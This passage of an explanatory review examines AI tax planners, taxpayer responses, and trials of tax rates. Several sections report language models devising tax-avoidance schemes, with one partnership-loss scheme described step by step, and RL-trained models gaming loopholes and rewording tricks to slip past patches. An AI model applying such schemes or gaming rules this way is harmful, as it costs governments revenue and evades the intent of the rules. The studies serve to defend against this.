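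These methods work in practice, but theory doesn't explain why they are needed or guarantee which outcome they will reach. Rawat describes a simulation by Michael Curry and colleagues with 100 workers, ten firms and a government, in which learners that all started training at once never found useful behaviour. Staged training fixed this, but one version of the economy could then settle into several quite different outcomes. In most of this research, Rawat writes, "convergence" means only that further training no longer changes the decision rules. That can happen when the planner has got stuck as well as when it has found the best tax.

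### The AI Economist against the Saez formula

Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in an economy where the Saez formula gives the best tax rates. Each of 100 workers chooses once how many hours to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's income. The trained planner arrived at nearly the same rates as the formula, and its welfare score was statistically indistinguishable from the formula's. This shows that two-level learning can find a known optimum, though it isn't needed in an economy this simple because a government could use the formula.

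In the trading world, the planner did better than the formula:

| Workers | Lead on weighted utility | Lead on equality times output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 8% | over 12% |
| 10 | over 2% | over 8.6% |

These results are averages over ten training runs and are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also tested four other ten-worker maps, in which water separates workers with access to wood from workers without it. The planner did best on every map for both goals. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except one, which was with a simplified version of the US federal income tax.

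The planner's leads were smaller with ten workers than with four. Two population sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the results don't show how large the lead would be in a country with millions of workers. The US schedule often beat the formula on equality times output, especially with ten workers, so the 8.6 per cent lead over the formula may overstate the planner's advantage over the best alternative.

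### Why the formula fell short

The elasticity is part of the answer. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at 0.87 by running the trading world under a range of flat taxes and measuring how total income changed. But when they tried many values in the formula, retraining the workers each time, a value of about 3 worked best.

The difference matters a great deal for tax rates. With the illustrative welfare weight of 0.4 and α of 2 used earlier, the formula gives a marginal rate of 26 per cent for an elasticity of 0.87 and 9 per cent for an elasticity of 3.

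Setting the elasticity at three times the first estimate works because it lowers every tax rate, which partly makes up for the formula's neglect of trade between the best builder and poorer workers. It doesn't mean that workers respond that strongly to taxes. The planner can lower only the rates that cause harm, while a single elasticity moves all of them together.

Zheng and colleagues measured the leads in the table against the formula with its best-performing elasticity, which gave the formula a fair chance in that respect. A government that relied on the standard estimate would have done worse. But it could have found the better value only by trying alternatives in a simulator, and if the simulator were wrong, the tuned formula would be wrong too.

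### A schedule without an explanation

A tax schedule is progressive if its rates rise with income and regressive if they fall. In the four-worker world, the US schedule is progressive and the Saez schedule is regressive. The planner's zigzag schedule is neither, because its rates peak between 39 and 160 coins and are low on either side.

A plausible reason for part of this is that incomes between 204 and 510 coins belong mostly to the best builder, so a low rate there encourages the builder to keep building and buying materials. The builder still pays the high rates on the income that falls in lower brackets, but those rates don't reduce what the builder keeps from one more house. The results fit this explanation. The least skilled workers earned 9 per cent more from trading than they did under the other taxes, and transfers from the best builder to everyone else were 46 per cent larger.

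This reasoning doesn't explain how the schedules vary from one map to another. Building a house takes both wood and stone, and on the divided maps only one side has wood. When the two best builders started on that side, the planner that maximised equality times output set lower taxes on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on incomes below 84. When they started on the other side, it set higher taxes on the higher incomes. Zheng and colleagues have no intuitive explanation for these differences, but treat them as evidence that the method adapts.

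They may be right, but a planner that had exploited quirks of each map would look much the same. Applying the taxes in conditions that differ from training can help tell the two apart. When other researchers tried the AI Economist's rules on unfamiliar types of worker, the rules did not generalize well. Researchers could also replace the zigzag with a schedule that rises or falls steadily and measure how much welfare is lost. A small loss would suggest that a legislature could have a tax it understands without losing much welfare. Zheng and colleagues leave the trade-off between simplicity and welfare to future research.

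The planner's choices are at least repeatable. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between tax schedules from separate training runs. The median was 0.15 for runs with the same map and goal, and 0.57 for runs that differed in either. If the measure covers the seven tax rates, 0.15 is equivalent to every rate differing by about 6 percentage points, roughly one of the planner's 5-point steps, and 0.57 is equivalent to about 22 points.

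Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run followed the same stages in the same order. Rawat notes that the researchers did not test whether a different starting point would lead to a different result. Ten runs that all start with workers from an untaxed economy could converge on the same schedule just because it is the easiest to reach from there. Rawat calls the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive", since they also depend on the chosen goal and on workers responding only in the ways the simulation allows.

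### A language model as planner

The planner in *LLM Economist* is an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. What it learns is stored in its instructions, and its network does not change. Before each tax year it receives histograms of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedule so far, and it replies with a change to each rate. Its instructions are to try varied schedules at first and settle on a good one later. With both instructions the planner reached 85 per cent of the best score, compared with 78 per cent without the instruction to explore and 63 per cent without the instruction to settle.

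According to the abstract of *LLM Economist*, the planner's taxes improve welfare "relative to Saez solutions". The results point the other way. In the main test, with 100 simulated workers and the seven US tax brackets, the scores were:

| Tax schedule | Welfare compared with US federal rates |
|---|---|
| Language model's schedule | +93% |
| Tuned "Saez" schedule | +114% |

The "Saez" schedule in this test comes from a simple local search rather than the Saez formula, because the researchers could not estimate a single elasticity for the seven brackets. They took the language model's final schedule, tried variations on it and kept the one that scored highest, which improved the score by about another 10 per cent.

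A second test had three brackets and workers who followed a standard utility formula. This time the researchers did use Saez's method, estimating elasticities from small changes to the language model's schedule. The resulting taxes again beat the language model's. The paper also describes a Saez baseline with an elasticity estimated once, at the start. The abstract may refer to that version, but neither comparison used it.

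The researchers argue that the Saez method needs the language model's schedule as a starting point. They may be right, but they report no search from the US rates, which would show whether the language model's schedule is an unusually good place to start. The figure for the best score may also depend on the search that began from the language model's schedule. That schedule scored 193, or 90 per cent of the tuned schedule's 214, and the paper elsewhere reports that the planner reached 90 per cent of the optimum. The "optimum" may therefore be just the best schedule anyone found.

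The 93 per cent gain over US rates is also less impressive than it sounds, because much of it may come from removing a penalty that the designers had added. In this test, they set the penalty for being dissatisfied with a tax schedule so that a mismatch of one bracket halves a worker's utility. Removing that mismatch would therefore double the worker's utility without anyone earning more. In one example, a worker's utility began about 30,000 units below what it would have been without the penalty, and by the end almost the whole gap had closed.

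Better language models search better. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o reached 98 per cent of the maximum score in 5,000 steps, while Llama reached 90 per cent. Both models are old by late 2026, so a current one would probably close most of the remaining gap. *LLM Economist* doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, which matters because the planner picks its words partly at random.

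### Planners that learn a model of society

The AI Economist's planner needs about a billion steps because it learns only from what happens in the simulator. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a planner alongside other networks that learn to predict how the simulated society will respond to it. The planner learns from those predictions as well as from the simulator.

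The predictions depend on traits that the planner can't observe, such as a worker's skill at building. One network uses completed runs to infer the hidden traits that would best explain each worker's behaviour. It learns by making the society's next state easier to predict, without being given the true traits. The run is still incomplete while a tax is in force, so a second network learns to make the same estimates from the run so far. The planner uses these estimates when it sets taxes.

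In the AI Economist's four-worker world, this planner led to about as much output as one trained with the AI Economist's basic learning algorithm, but more equality. Output was much lower under a third planner, whose learned model left out hidden traits. Zhang and colleagues present these results in charts. They compare only learning methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether their planner beats the Saez formula.

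The method's main attraction for a government is that it might need less real experience. In another of the team's experiments, a planner chose sites for five facilities used by eight simulated people, and the method matched the basic algorithm's final result in fewer steps than any other method tested. Such savings would be valuable in an economy that produces one result a year. But a model learned from few results, like a simulator written by hand, can contain errors that the planner exploits.

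Guessing hidden skill from people's behaviour also gives the planner an estimate of their earning power, which tax authorities can't observe. In the trading world every worker faces the same schedule, so the planner can't tax one worker more for seeming talented. A planner that could adjust personal exemptions or credits could tax people this way, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred traits are hard to interpret.

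### Similar output from very different taxes

The choice of learning method can matter a great deal. In a 2026 study, Guo and colleagues used four methods to train planners in the same type of simulated economy, which had two governments. The tax and spending settings below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | IPPO | MAPPO | MAA2C | MGPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax level | 4 | 39 | 41 | 8 |
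| Income tax slope | 64 | 11 | 13 | 56 |
| Public spending | 98 | 49 | 51 | 97 |
| GDP (millions) | 5.16 | 5.32 | 5.35 | 5.37 |
| Average household consumption (thousands) | 26.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 24.8 |
| Gini coefficient of income | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

GDP differs by only 4 per cent between the methods, although their taxes have little in common and households consume almost three times as much under one as under another. A finance ministry that judged these planners by GDP would have little reason to prefer one over another.

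MGPPO, the team's own method, had the highest GDP and the lowest inequality. With five governments it still had the lowest inequality, but also the lowest GDP of the four methods. This is partly because the reward multiplies equality by the logarithm of output. At this scale, a 4 per cent rise in output adds only about a quarter of a per cent to the score, while a modest fall in inequality adds far more.

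MAPPO and MAA2C chose almost the same settings with five governments as with two, and with five governments IPPO's settings were close to theirs. These three methods may agree because they barely moved from where they started, since MGPPO's settings brought less inequality in both cases. Guo and colleagues tested each method 20 times and found little variation. Those tests varied the random events in the evaluation, so they show that a trained planner behaves steadily, but not that retraining would produce the same taxes.

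### Whether a simpler search would do as well

Nobody knows whether a simpler method could match the AI Economist's planner. Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no tax, the US schedule and the Saez formula. They tuned only one number in the formula, the elasticity, while the planner could set seven rates separately and change them every year. Some of the planner's lead may come from this extra freedom. A simpler method would start from a reasonable fixed schedule, raise or lower one rate by 5 percentage points, let the workers adapt, and keep any change that helps. Each round would require 14 trials, two for each rate. If this method reached the same score, a government could use a fixed schedule instead of a neural network.

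According to Rawat, all seven learning methods in TaxAI achieved higher welfare than a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions so far. But the learning methods also trained the households, so part of the advantage may come from households managing their money better rather than from better taxes.

Rawat also reports that a later planner from TaxAI's lead author produced four times as much GDP per person as the Saez formula, and 19 times as much as the 2022 US federal income tax. The formula is designed to maximise welfare in a static economy, so GDP is the wrong test of it. No plausible change to American income tax would multiply output by 19, so that result is better evidence of something strange in the simulated economy than of a good tax.

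Rawat describes a comparison of nine learning algorithms on a related task, setting interest rates, in a model fitted to American data from 1955 to 2025. The best performer was an old method that stores a value for each action in each situation in a table, without a neural network. Rawat considers the finding preliminary, but it makes sense because the model describes the economy with four numbers. A planner that sets a flat tax from a few averages faces a problem of similar size. Neural networks should be more useful when a planner has many levers or detailed data.

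In *Economic World Model*, Mi and colleagues tested a language model that could try taxes in a simulator and compared it only with one that couldn't. The gain in simulated GDP was 10.3 per cent in a version of the economy that included the pandemic, but this doesn't show that a language model proposes better candidate taxes than a plain search would.

Computing cost is a weaker argument against learning than it used to be. Rawat puts the AI Economist's main experiments at several thousand GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Training in a newer version of the same trading world takes minutes. *LLM Economist* needs only 3,000 to 6,000 steps, but each step involves 100 calls to a language model. At the speed the paper reports for eight graphics processors, a run takes three to seven hours. A finance ministry could afford any of this. Training the planner many times, with different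 starting points and in several simulators, costs more, but it is the only way to find out whether the planner keeps choosing the same taxes.

Central-bank research provides an example of testing a trained program outside the simulator it learned in. Rawat reports that Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer trained a program to set interest rates in one model of the American economy, where it cut the central bank's measure of failure by more than 35 per cent compared with standard rules. They then ran the learned rules in 11 other economic models, built by different people on different assumptions, and inflation and output still varied less than under the standard rules. By contrast, the gains reported for the AI Economist, *LLM Economist* and TaxAI's planners were each measured in the simulator that trained the planner.

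## How taxpayers and rival governments respond

Taxpayers can respond to a tax in more ways than the planners' simulators allow. Suppose the household in the opening example learns that the rate on its top $20,000 of income will rise from 30 to 37 per cent.

| Response | What the household might do | In the simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Work less | Turn down overtime | In all of them |
| Shift income in time | Move a bonus into another year | Seen in the AI Economist |
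| Relabel it | Take profits from a company instead of wages | In none |
| Hide it | Work for cash and not report it | In none |
| Move it abroad | Put savings in a country with lower taxes | Only in the simulation by Guo and colleagues |
| Lobby | Campaign for an exemption | In none, though workers in *LLM Economist* can vote |

The elasticity of taxable income combines all of these responses except lobbying, but they cost the government different amounts. If an earner taxed at 37 per cent turns down $1,000 of overtime, the government loses $370. If she moves a $1,000 bonus into next year, the government collects the $370 a year late. If she takes the $1,000 through a company that pays 20 per cent, the government still collects $200. A planner whose data show only a fall in wages can't distinguish these cases, so it may cut a rate that was doing little harm.

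Lobbyists would probably start trying to influence the designers' assumptions. In the toy economy, raising the assumed elasticity from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the best flat tax from 60 to 33 per cent. An industry that wanted lower taxes could fund research that supports the higher number, and few voters would follow the argument.

### Good years and bad years

Suppose a consultant earns an average of $60,000 a year and can choose when to bill her clients. She can bill $60,000 each year, or $20,000 one year and $100,000 the next.

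| Tax schedule | Two-year tax, even billing | Two-year tax, alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Falling rates: 40% up to $50,000, 20% above | $44,000 | $38,000 |
| Rising rates: 20% up to $50,000, 40% above | $28,000 | $34,000 |

Under falling rates, moving $40,000 from the first year to the second saves $14,000 in first-year tax, because most of that money would have been taxed at 40 per cent. It adds $8,000 to the second year's bill, because all of it is then taxed at 20 per cent. Under rising rates, the same move saves $10,000 in the first year and adds $16,000 in the second.

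Zheng and colleagues report that high earners in the AI Economist learned to time their income to reduce their taxes, without anyone programming them to. The simulation makes this easy because a builder can buy wood and stone in one year, which lowers that year's income, and build the houses in the next. The planner's zigzag tax schedule makes it worthwhile because rates drop sharply above 160 coins.

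The researchers found no tax gaming under the US-style schedule, but their measure guaranteed that result. They compared the tax each worker paid with the tax on the same average income earned evenly. When rates are fixed and never fall as income rises, earning the same total unevenly cannot lower the tax. The finding therefore does not show whether workers tried to time their income.

Gaming tended to increase along with revenue under all the taxes tested. The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected the most overall. It had no particular incentive to eliminate gaming because its reward was welfare, and it also achieved higher welfare than the other taxes.

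A government could remove the incentive by taxing each person's average income over several years. The consultant would then owe the same under either billing pattern. But if the planner resets the rates every year, the law would also have to specify which year's rates apply to the average. Leaving the incentive in place would be unfair to people on a salary, such as nurses, who can't choose when to be paid the way a consultant or a company owner can.

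### Less tax, with nothing hidden

Mi and colleagues report "tax evasion behavior" among TaxAI's trained households, though elsewhere in the paper they call it avoidance. The households could not have evaded tax, because they choose only their working hours and savings, and the simulation taxes their true income, wealth and spending.

The claim comes from a comparison of three kinds of household over 300 simulated years. One kind acted at random, another followed the rule the researchers used with their genetic algorithm, and the third learned its behaviour through MADDPG. The MADDPG households paid the least tax and had by far the highest utility. They also worked less and consumed less, which could explain the smaller tax bills. Households that value rest might have made the same choices without taxes. To find out, the researchers would have to run the trained households again in an untaxed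 economy.

A simulator could include evasion by letting households report less than they earn, with some chance of detection. If anyone caught must pay the missing tax plus an equal penalty, someone with a marginal rate of 37 per cent who hides $1,000 gains $370 if undetected and loses $370 if caught. A purely calculating household would hide income whenever the chance of detection was below one half. Most employees hide much less than that, partly because their employers report their wages, so a planner trained on calculating households would overestimate evasion. TaxAI includes no evasion, so a planner trained there would not account for it.

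### Language models as tax advisers

Elaborate tax avoidance requires expensive expert advice. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* reports that many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. If AI made the same advice cheap, schemes that only rich people and large companies use today could spread to millions of other taxpayers. A simulator built on past records would not predict that spread.

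The paper tests language models on Shelter Check, a collection of 36 known American tax schemes. Most come from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. For each scheme, experts wrote out the relevant law, the taxpayer's starting position, the goal and the steps. This took at least nine hours per scheme. They also wrote a version with one step changed so that the scheme fails.

| Task | Models | Result |
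|---|---|---|
| Recognise that a scheme is at least arguable | o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 | 34 or 35 of 36 |
| Reject a sabotaged scheme as not even arguable | o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 | 24, 16 and 22 of 36 |
| Fill in one missing step | o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 | Fully right just over half the time at best |
| Devise a working scheme from the law, starting position and goal | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 | 11 and 7 of 36 |

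One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. An investment fund makes two opposite bets, so that one must lose whatever the other gains, say $1 million. The fund closes the losing bet while the taxpayer owns 90 per cent of it, which gives her a loss of $900,000. Other investors then put in money until her share is only 10 per cent. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and her share of the gain is $100,000. She can report a net loss of $800,000 on a pair of bets that broke even. (The figures are invented.)

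All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are better read as a minimum. The models were worst at judging schemes. When they graded complete schemes that other models had written, the rank correlation between their grades and an expert's was only 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is a bigger problem for a tax authority than for a tax adviser, because the authority has to decide which of thousands of possible schemes deserve attention. The adviser needs only one scheme that works and can pay a lawyer to check the best few.

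The paper says that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. But the figure it cites is an IRS projection of the whole gap between tax owed and tax paid, which also includes honest mistakes and hidden income, so the schemes must cost less than that. The researchers have published only five of the 36 schemes, to avoid helping people who want to use them, and have shared the full set with researchers at the IRS.

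### Searching the law step by step

A more systematic approach is to translate the law into formal rules and have a program search them. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) shows the advantage on a single known inconsistency in the US tax code. The language model GPT-4o found it with only one of three prompting methods, and the paper concludes that reliable detection needs a logic program working on formal rules.

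Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, searched for whole tax-avoidance schemes. They wrote a small set of tax and company laws as logical rules and started with an American company that owns a patent. The program could set up subsidiaries in several countries, license the patent to them and transfer it once. They fixed sales at $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. Bermuda had low taxes and negligible sales.

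The search produced thousands of company structures, and the researchers compared those that sold in all four countries. These structures did the same business, so a well-designed tax system should have left them with about the same profit. Instead, their profits clustered at distinct levels. Structures at the highest level used two provisions of Dutch law about three times each on average, compared with less than once each at the lower levels.

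A second program then looked for what the most profitable structures had in common. It found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it on to the others. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

The second program's output could also serve as a draft rule against the scheme. By the paper's figures, the program caught about two-thirds of the avoidance structures, and about one in six of the structures it flagged was not avoidance. The paper reports a catch rate of 99 per cent, but its combined score matches its other figures only if two of the labels are swapped. Fratrič and colleagues advise targeting only the most severe cases, because a rule that blocks ordinary business can do more harm than the loophole.

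The researchers chose the laws and countries to suit a scheme they already knew, so their search was easier than finding an unknown loophole. They named translating law into rules as the greatest remaining challenge. That work is quickly getting easier. When Han and colleagues asked models to turn tax forms and instructions into code in a single pass, the code from GPT-5.5 at a medium setting got 17.5 per cent of test returns right, while GPT-6's got 95 per cent right. But forms leave out many of the definitions and treaty terms that schemes like the Double Irish depend on.

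### Patches and searches

When regulators close one loophole, taxpayers start looking for another. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, simulated this cycle using 32 real sets of rules that had once contained loopholes, including the international tax rules on shifting profits between countries. They removed the fixes that regulators had later made, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Each time the model found one, the simulation added a written patch to the rules and training continued.

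The model rediscovered loopholes matching 61 per cent of the historical fixes, and 80 per cent in the profit-shifting case. An untrained copy given the same number of attempts matched 54 per cent overall. Much of the result may therefore come from information already in the model, since these loopholes are well documented. Making penalties 20 times as large delayed the first discovery but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found.

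Liu and colleagues also ran five of the cases, none of them about tax, for 100 rounds instead of ten. In four of them, scores peaked early and were lower afterwards, so patching did reduce the gains. But the model kept finding loopholes, as many as 65 in one case, and its later plans often used the same trick, reworded to comply with the patches. The exact counts are less reliable than the pattern because language models simulated the consequences and judged the matches.

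Changing the legal definition of a company is a weak way to stop people from using one to avoid tax. A household that spends $2,500 on paperwork to set up a company and saves $3,400 in tax gains $900, while the government loses $3,400. A legislature could ban companies with only one worker, but the earner could then hire her husband. If the gap between the tax rates on wages and company profits were below 12.5 percentage points instead of 17, the company would cost more than it saved, however the law defined it.

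A planner is well placed to make this kind of repair if it controls both rates and its simulator includes the company. But it would struggle to keep up with advisers, who can search a copy of the tax code thousands of times a day, while the planner sees the results of a real tax once a year. A government would therefore do better to run the search itself before each new schedule takes effect. It could apply Fratrič and colleagues' comparison to every proposal, looking for structures that do the same business but pay very different tax. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest using their method to test draft rules, with human experts checking the findings.

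### Predicting the planner

Publishing a frozen decision rule helps taxpayers plan, but it also helps them game the rule. Suppose the rule implies that the household's top rate will fall from 37 back to 30 per cent next year. Delaying $20,000 of income until then would save the household $1,400 in tax.

People respond strongly to such opportunities. Britain announced a 50 per cent top rate of income tax about a year before it took effect in 2010, and the tax authority later estimated that high earners had brought forward £16 billion to £18 billion of income. With a planner, the response could also affect later tax rates. If many people delay income because they expect a cut, this year's incomes fall, and a planner that treats the fall as a sign of recession may cut rates further.

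Capping yearly rate changes limits how much taxpayers can save by delaying income. If no rate can move by more than two percentage points a year, delaying $20,000 of income by a year saves at most $400.

Keeping the rule secret would make taxes harder to predict, but that uncertainty would discourage firms from investing. The rule might not stay secret either, because advisers with many clients could compare the planner's choices over the years and build a model that imitates the planner.

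### Teaching the planner the wrong lesson

Taxpayers can study a frozen tax rule but can't change it. If the planner keeps learning, they can also influence what it learns, which is a worse problem. Taxpayers in a top bracket may be few enough to coordinate this.

Suppose 1,000 people each have $1 million of income in the top bracket, and the planner raises the top rate from 40 to 45 per cent. They all delay a fifth of that income by a year, which costs each of them about $4,400 at 4 per cent interest. In the planner's data, the share people keep has fallen by about 8 per cent and their income has fallen by 20 per cent. The planner therefore estimates an elasticity of about 2.4, when the true figure might be 0.25, and returns the rate to 40 per cent, which saves each person $50,000 a year.

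Some taxpayers would leave it to others to delay their income, since everyone in the bracket benefits from the tax cut. But a few large advisory firms could recommend the same delay to all their clients, and the delay is legal. To resist this, the planner should learn only from income added up over several years, which would include the delayed income when it arrived, although the planner would then learn more slowly. The government could also compare tax records with evidence that is harder to shift, such as hours worked.

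Workers may also work less to hide how productive they are, which economists call the ratchet effect. If a good year leads to higher taxes in later years, a worker has a reason to avoid good years. Small simulations are especially vulnerable to this problem. In the AI Economist's four-worker economy, the planner receives each worker's income from the previous year, and the best builder's choices make up a large part of its training data.

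### Competition for capital

The Double Irish moved profits on paper while staff and customers stayed where they were. Real investment can move too, and then one country's tax affects another's economy. Guo and colleagues study this with several economies, each with its own government and 100 households. Capital moves between them according to a rule from a standard model of tax competition:

change in capital = −φ × (own capital tax − average capital tax) × own capital

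φ (phi) sets how easily capital moves between economies. Suppose φ is 1, its value late in training, and two economies each have 100 units of capital. The first taxes capital at 25 per cent and the second at 15 per cent. The average is 20 per cent, so five units move from the first economy to the second in a year.

When the economies differ in size, it matters which of the paper's two averages is used, the simple one or the one weighted by capital. If the first economy had 300 units, the simple average would still be 20 per cent. The first would lose 15 units and the second would gain five, so ten units would vanish. With the weighted average of 22.5 per cent, the first would lose 7.5 units and the second would gain 7.5.

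With two governments, the Gini coefficient of income was 5.0 per cent lower and GDP 4.1 per cent higher under the team's MGPPO method than under IPPO, a standard method in which each participant learns separately. Capital could move under both methods, so these figures don't measure the effect of competition. Measuring it would require comparing the same planners with and without capital flows, or with one planner in charge of both economies. The figures are also averages across the two economies, so they don't show whether one government gained at the other's expense.

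### A race to lower rates, or a truce

Economists often expect tax competition to become a race to the bottom, in which governments undercut each other until capital is barely taxed. The pressure to undercut should grow with the number of governments, because each one has less effect on the average tax rate. Under the capital-flow rule with φ at 1, a government that sets its tax rate ten percentage points above that of equally large rivals loses 5 per cent of its capital a year with one rival and 8 per cent with four.

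MGPPO's average capital-tax setting generally rose as the researchers added governments, so the trained planners didn't race to cut taxes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 17 with two governments and 23 with five. It fell only in the largest test, with 50 governments.

Tacit coordination is one possible explanation. Each government sees what the others did in the previous period, so planners could learn to keep rates high without communicating. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital, tax it at 20 per cent and collect 20 a year. One cuts its rate to 18 per cent. If the other keeps its rate unchanged, capital flows into the first country at about 1 per cent a year, and that country collects less than before for about 11 years and more after that. If the other country matches the cut a year later, both collect about 18 a year from then on. A patient planner would therefore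 cut its rate only if the other country would not match the cut.

A better explanation for the study's results is that the planners seem to have learned little about the capital tax. In the equations that Guo and colleagues publish, this tax raises no revenue, and its only direct effect is to drive capital away. A government that understood this would choose the lowest setting available, but planners trained with each of the four methods chose settings between 16 and 23. They had little incentive to learn more, because their reward barely responds to output. If capital matters as much to output as it does in TaxAI, losing 5 per cent of it lowers output by 1.7 per cent but the reward by only about 0.1 per cent that year.

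Researchers could test for coordination by forcing one planner to cut its tax for a few years. If the others followed, then raised their taxes again once the forced cut ended, they would be enforcing a truce on tax cuts. Economists have used this test on pricing algorithms, and found some that learned to keep prices high by punishing rivals that cut them. A truce between tax planners might be more welcome than one between shops. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large companies' profits, to stop undercutting one another. But they negotiated the agreement in public, and their legislatures could reject it.

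## Running it on a real economy: trials, monitoring and lessons from automated administration

The AI Economist's planner learned from about a billion steps of simulation, or ten million tax years. Britain has had an income tax continuously since 1842, which is fewer than 190 tax years. Zheng and colleagues describe their results as "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They want simulations that match real data and planners whose choices people can explain. Even if both conditions were met, a planner would get only one new result a year from a real economy. That result would arrive late and include the effects of everything else that happened that year.

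Henderson and colleagues use the term "advertisement fallacy" for the belief that learning methods proven in online advertising will work unchanged in government. An advertiser learns within seconds whether someone clicked, but a tax agency has to choose all of next year's audits before it sees the results of this year's, and some results take years. Audits of small sites also usually finish before audits of large ones, so the delays aren't random. A planner would have the same problem with tax returns, because the simplest ones come in first. It would learn little from early results about people with complicated finances, who are often the richest.

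### Telling a tax change from a recession

Suppose a country raises a flat tax from 30 to 33 per cent and the elasticity is 0.25. People keep 67 cents of each dollar instead of 70, so reported incomes should end up about 1.1 per cent lower. Suppose also that income growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points a year. A shortfall of 1.1 per cent could come from the tax or from an ordinary slowdown. Waiting doesn't help much, because each extra year adds new shocks.

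To detect a tax's effect, the planner would have to keep changing the rate. If it switched between 30 and 33 per cent every year, and people adjusted at once, it would need about 27 years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual statistical standard. Distinguishing an elasticity of 0.25 from one of 0.5 would take about as long. In the toy economy, that difference lowers the best flat tax from 60 to 33 per cent.

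Comparing people who face different taxes in the same year is much faster, because a recession hits both groups. The figures below assume that a region's growth typically differs from the national average by 1.5 percentage points, and that one person's income typically changes by 30 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to tax.

| Who faces the higher rate | What it takes to detect the effect |
|---|---|
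| The whole country, in alternate years | 27 years |
| Half of all regions, chosen at random | 60 regions for one year |
| Half of a sample of taxpayers, chosen at random | 24,000 people for one year |

A good planner makes the national comparison even less reliable. If it cuts taxes whenever a recession begins, low taxes and low incomes will appear together in its data, and if it keeps training on those data, it could wrongly learn that tax cuts make people poorer.

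### Learning from past reforms

The least intrusive option is to run no experiments. Economists normally estimate an elasticity from past tax changes and use it in a formula to recommend a rate, with no further variation once the rate is in force. This exposes taxpayers to no extra risk, but legislatures don't choose reforms at random. They often cut top rates when top incomes are rising anyway, which makes the cuts look more effective than they were.

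Estimates from the same period can therefore differ widely. In 1995 Martin Feldstein used the American tax reform of 1986 to estimate an elasticity of 1 or more. In 2002 Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez used several reforms from the 1980s and estimated about 0.4. The revenue-maximising flat tax is 50 per cent if the elasticity is 1 and 71 per cent if it is 0.4. A planner trained only on past reforms would have the same uncertainty about the elasticity, and nothing it did afterwards would resolve it.

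### Randomised trials

In 2018 the provincial government of Kasaï-Central, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, ran a randomised trial of tax rates in the city of Kananga. It assigned 38,028 properties either the usual property tax, which was a flat yearly fee, or a reduced fee. *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates* (Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel, 2024) reports how many owners paid.

| Fee charged | Owners who paid | Revenue per 100 owners, in full fees |
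|---|---|---|
| Full fee | 5.6% | 5.6 |
| 17% off | 6.7% | 5.6 |
| 33% off | 10% | 6.7 |
| 50% off | 13% | 6.5 |

Based on one season of collection, the fee that would raise the most money was an estimated 34 per cent below the existing one. National statistics might never have been enough to work this out.

The revenue-maximising fee held only for the tax collectors the city had at the time. Among owners who received a letter mentioning the consequences of not paying, it was 41 per cent higher. Replacing the weakest quarter of collectors with average ones would have had a similar effect, bringing the best fee almost back to its original level. According to Bergeron and colleagues, choosing the fee with the better collectors in mind would raise revenue by 77 per cent. A planner that could change only the fee would get the smaller gain of 61 per cent, which comes from setting the best fee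 first and improving collection later.

The trial was also unusually easy to defend, because nobody paid more than the normal fee. The tax notices didn't mention a discount, and only 2.8 per cent of owners knew they had one, so few had reason to feel cheated. A rich country could hardly keep a trial of income tax rates so quiet. The trial also measured whether people paid, in a city where fewer than one owner in ten did, so the results are little help in predicting whether a change in income tax would lead a nurse in Denmark to work fewer shifts.

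Finland's basic income trial came closer to that question. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group. Random selection protects a trial from events that affect both groups alike, such as recessions, but in January 2018 the government also brought in stricter conditions for unemployment benefits, which affected the two groups differently. Researchers therefore couldn't say how much of the difference came from the basic income.

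Trials on individuals also miss effects on other people, such as the poorer workers in the AI Economist simulation, who lost sales when the best builder's tax rose. In a real trial, some of these people would be in the comparison group, and their losses would make the tax look less harmful than it was. Regional trials catch more of these effects, but people can move or shop across the border, and few countries could put 60 regions in a trial. Britain introduced its poll tax in Scotland in 1989, a year before England and Wales. Many Scots resented being the guinea pigs, although the early start was not designed as an experiment, and the rest of Britain got the tax before anyone could have learned much from Scotland.

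### Why welfare is harder to learn than revenue

The Kananga trial looked for the fee that raised the most money. A government can count revenue, but welfare is harder to measure. *Adaptive Maximization of Social Welfare* (Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy, 2024) studies a government that learns the best tax only by trying different ones. In the basic model, people arrive one at a time and decide whether to do something taxed, such as buying a product. Suppose a buyer would accept a tax of up to 60 cents. If the tax is 20 cents, she buys, the government collects 20 cents and she is 40 cents better off. Welfare is her gain multiplied by a welfare weight, plus the revenue.

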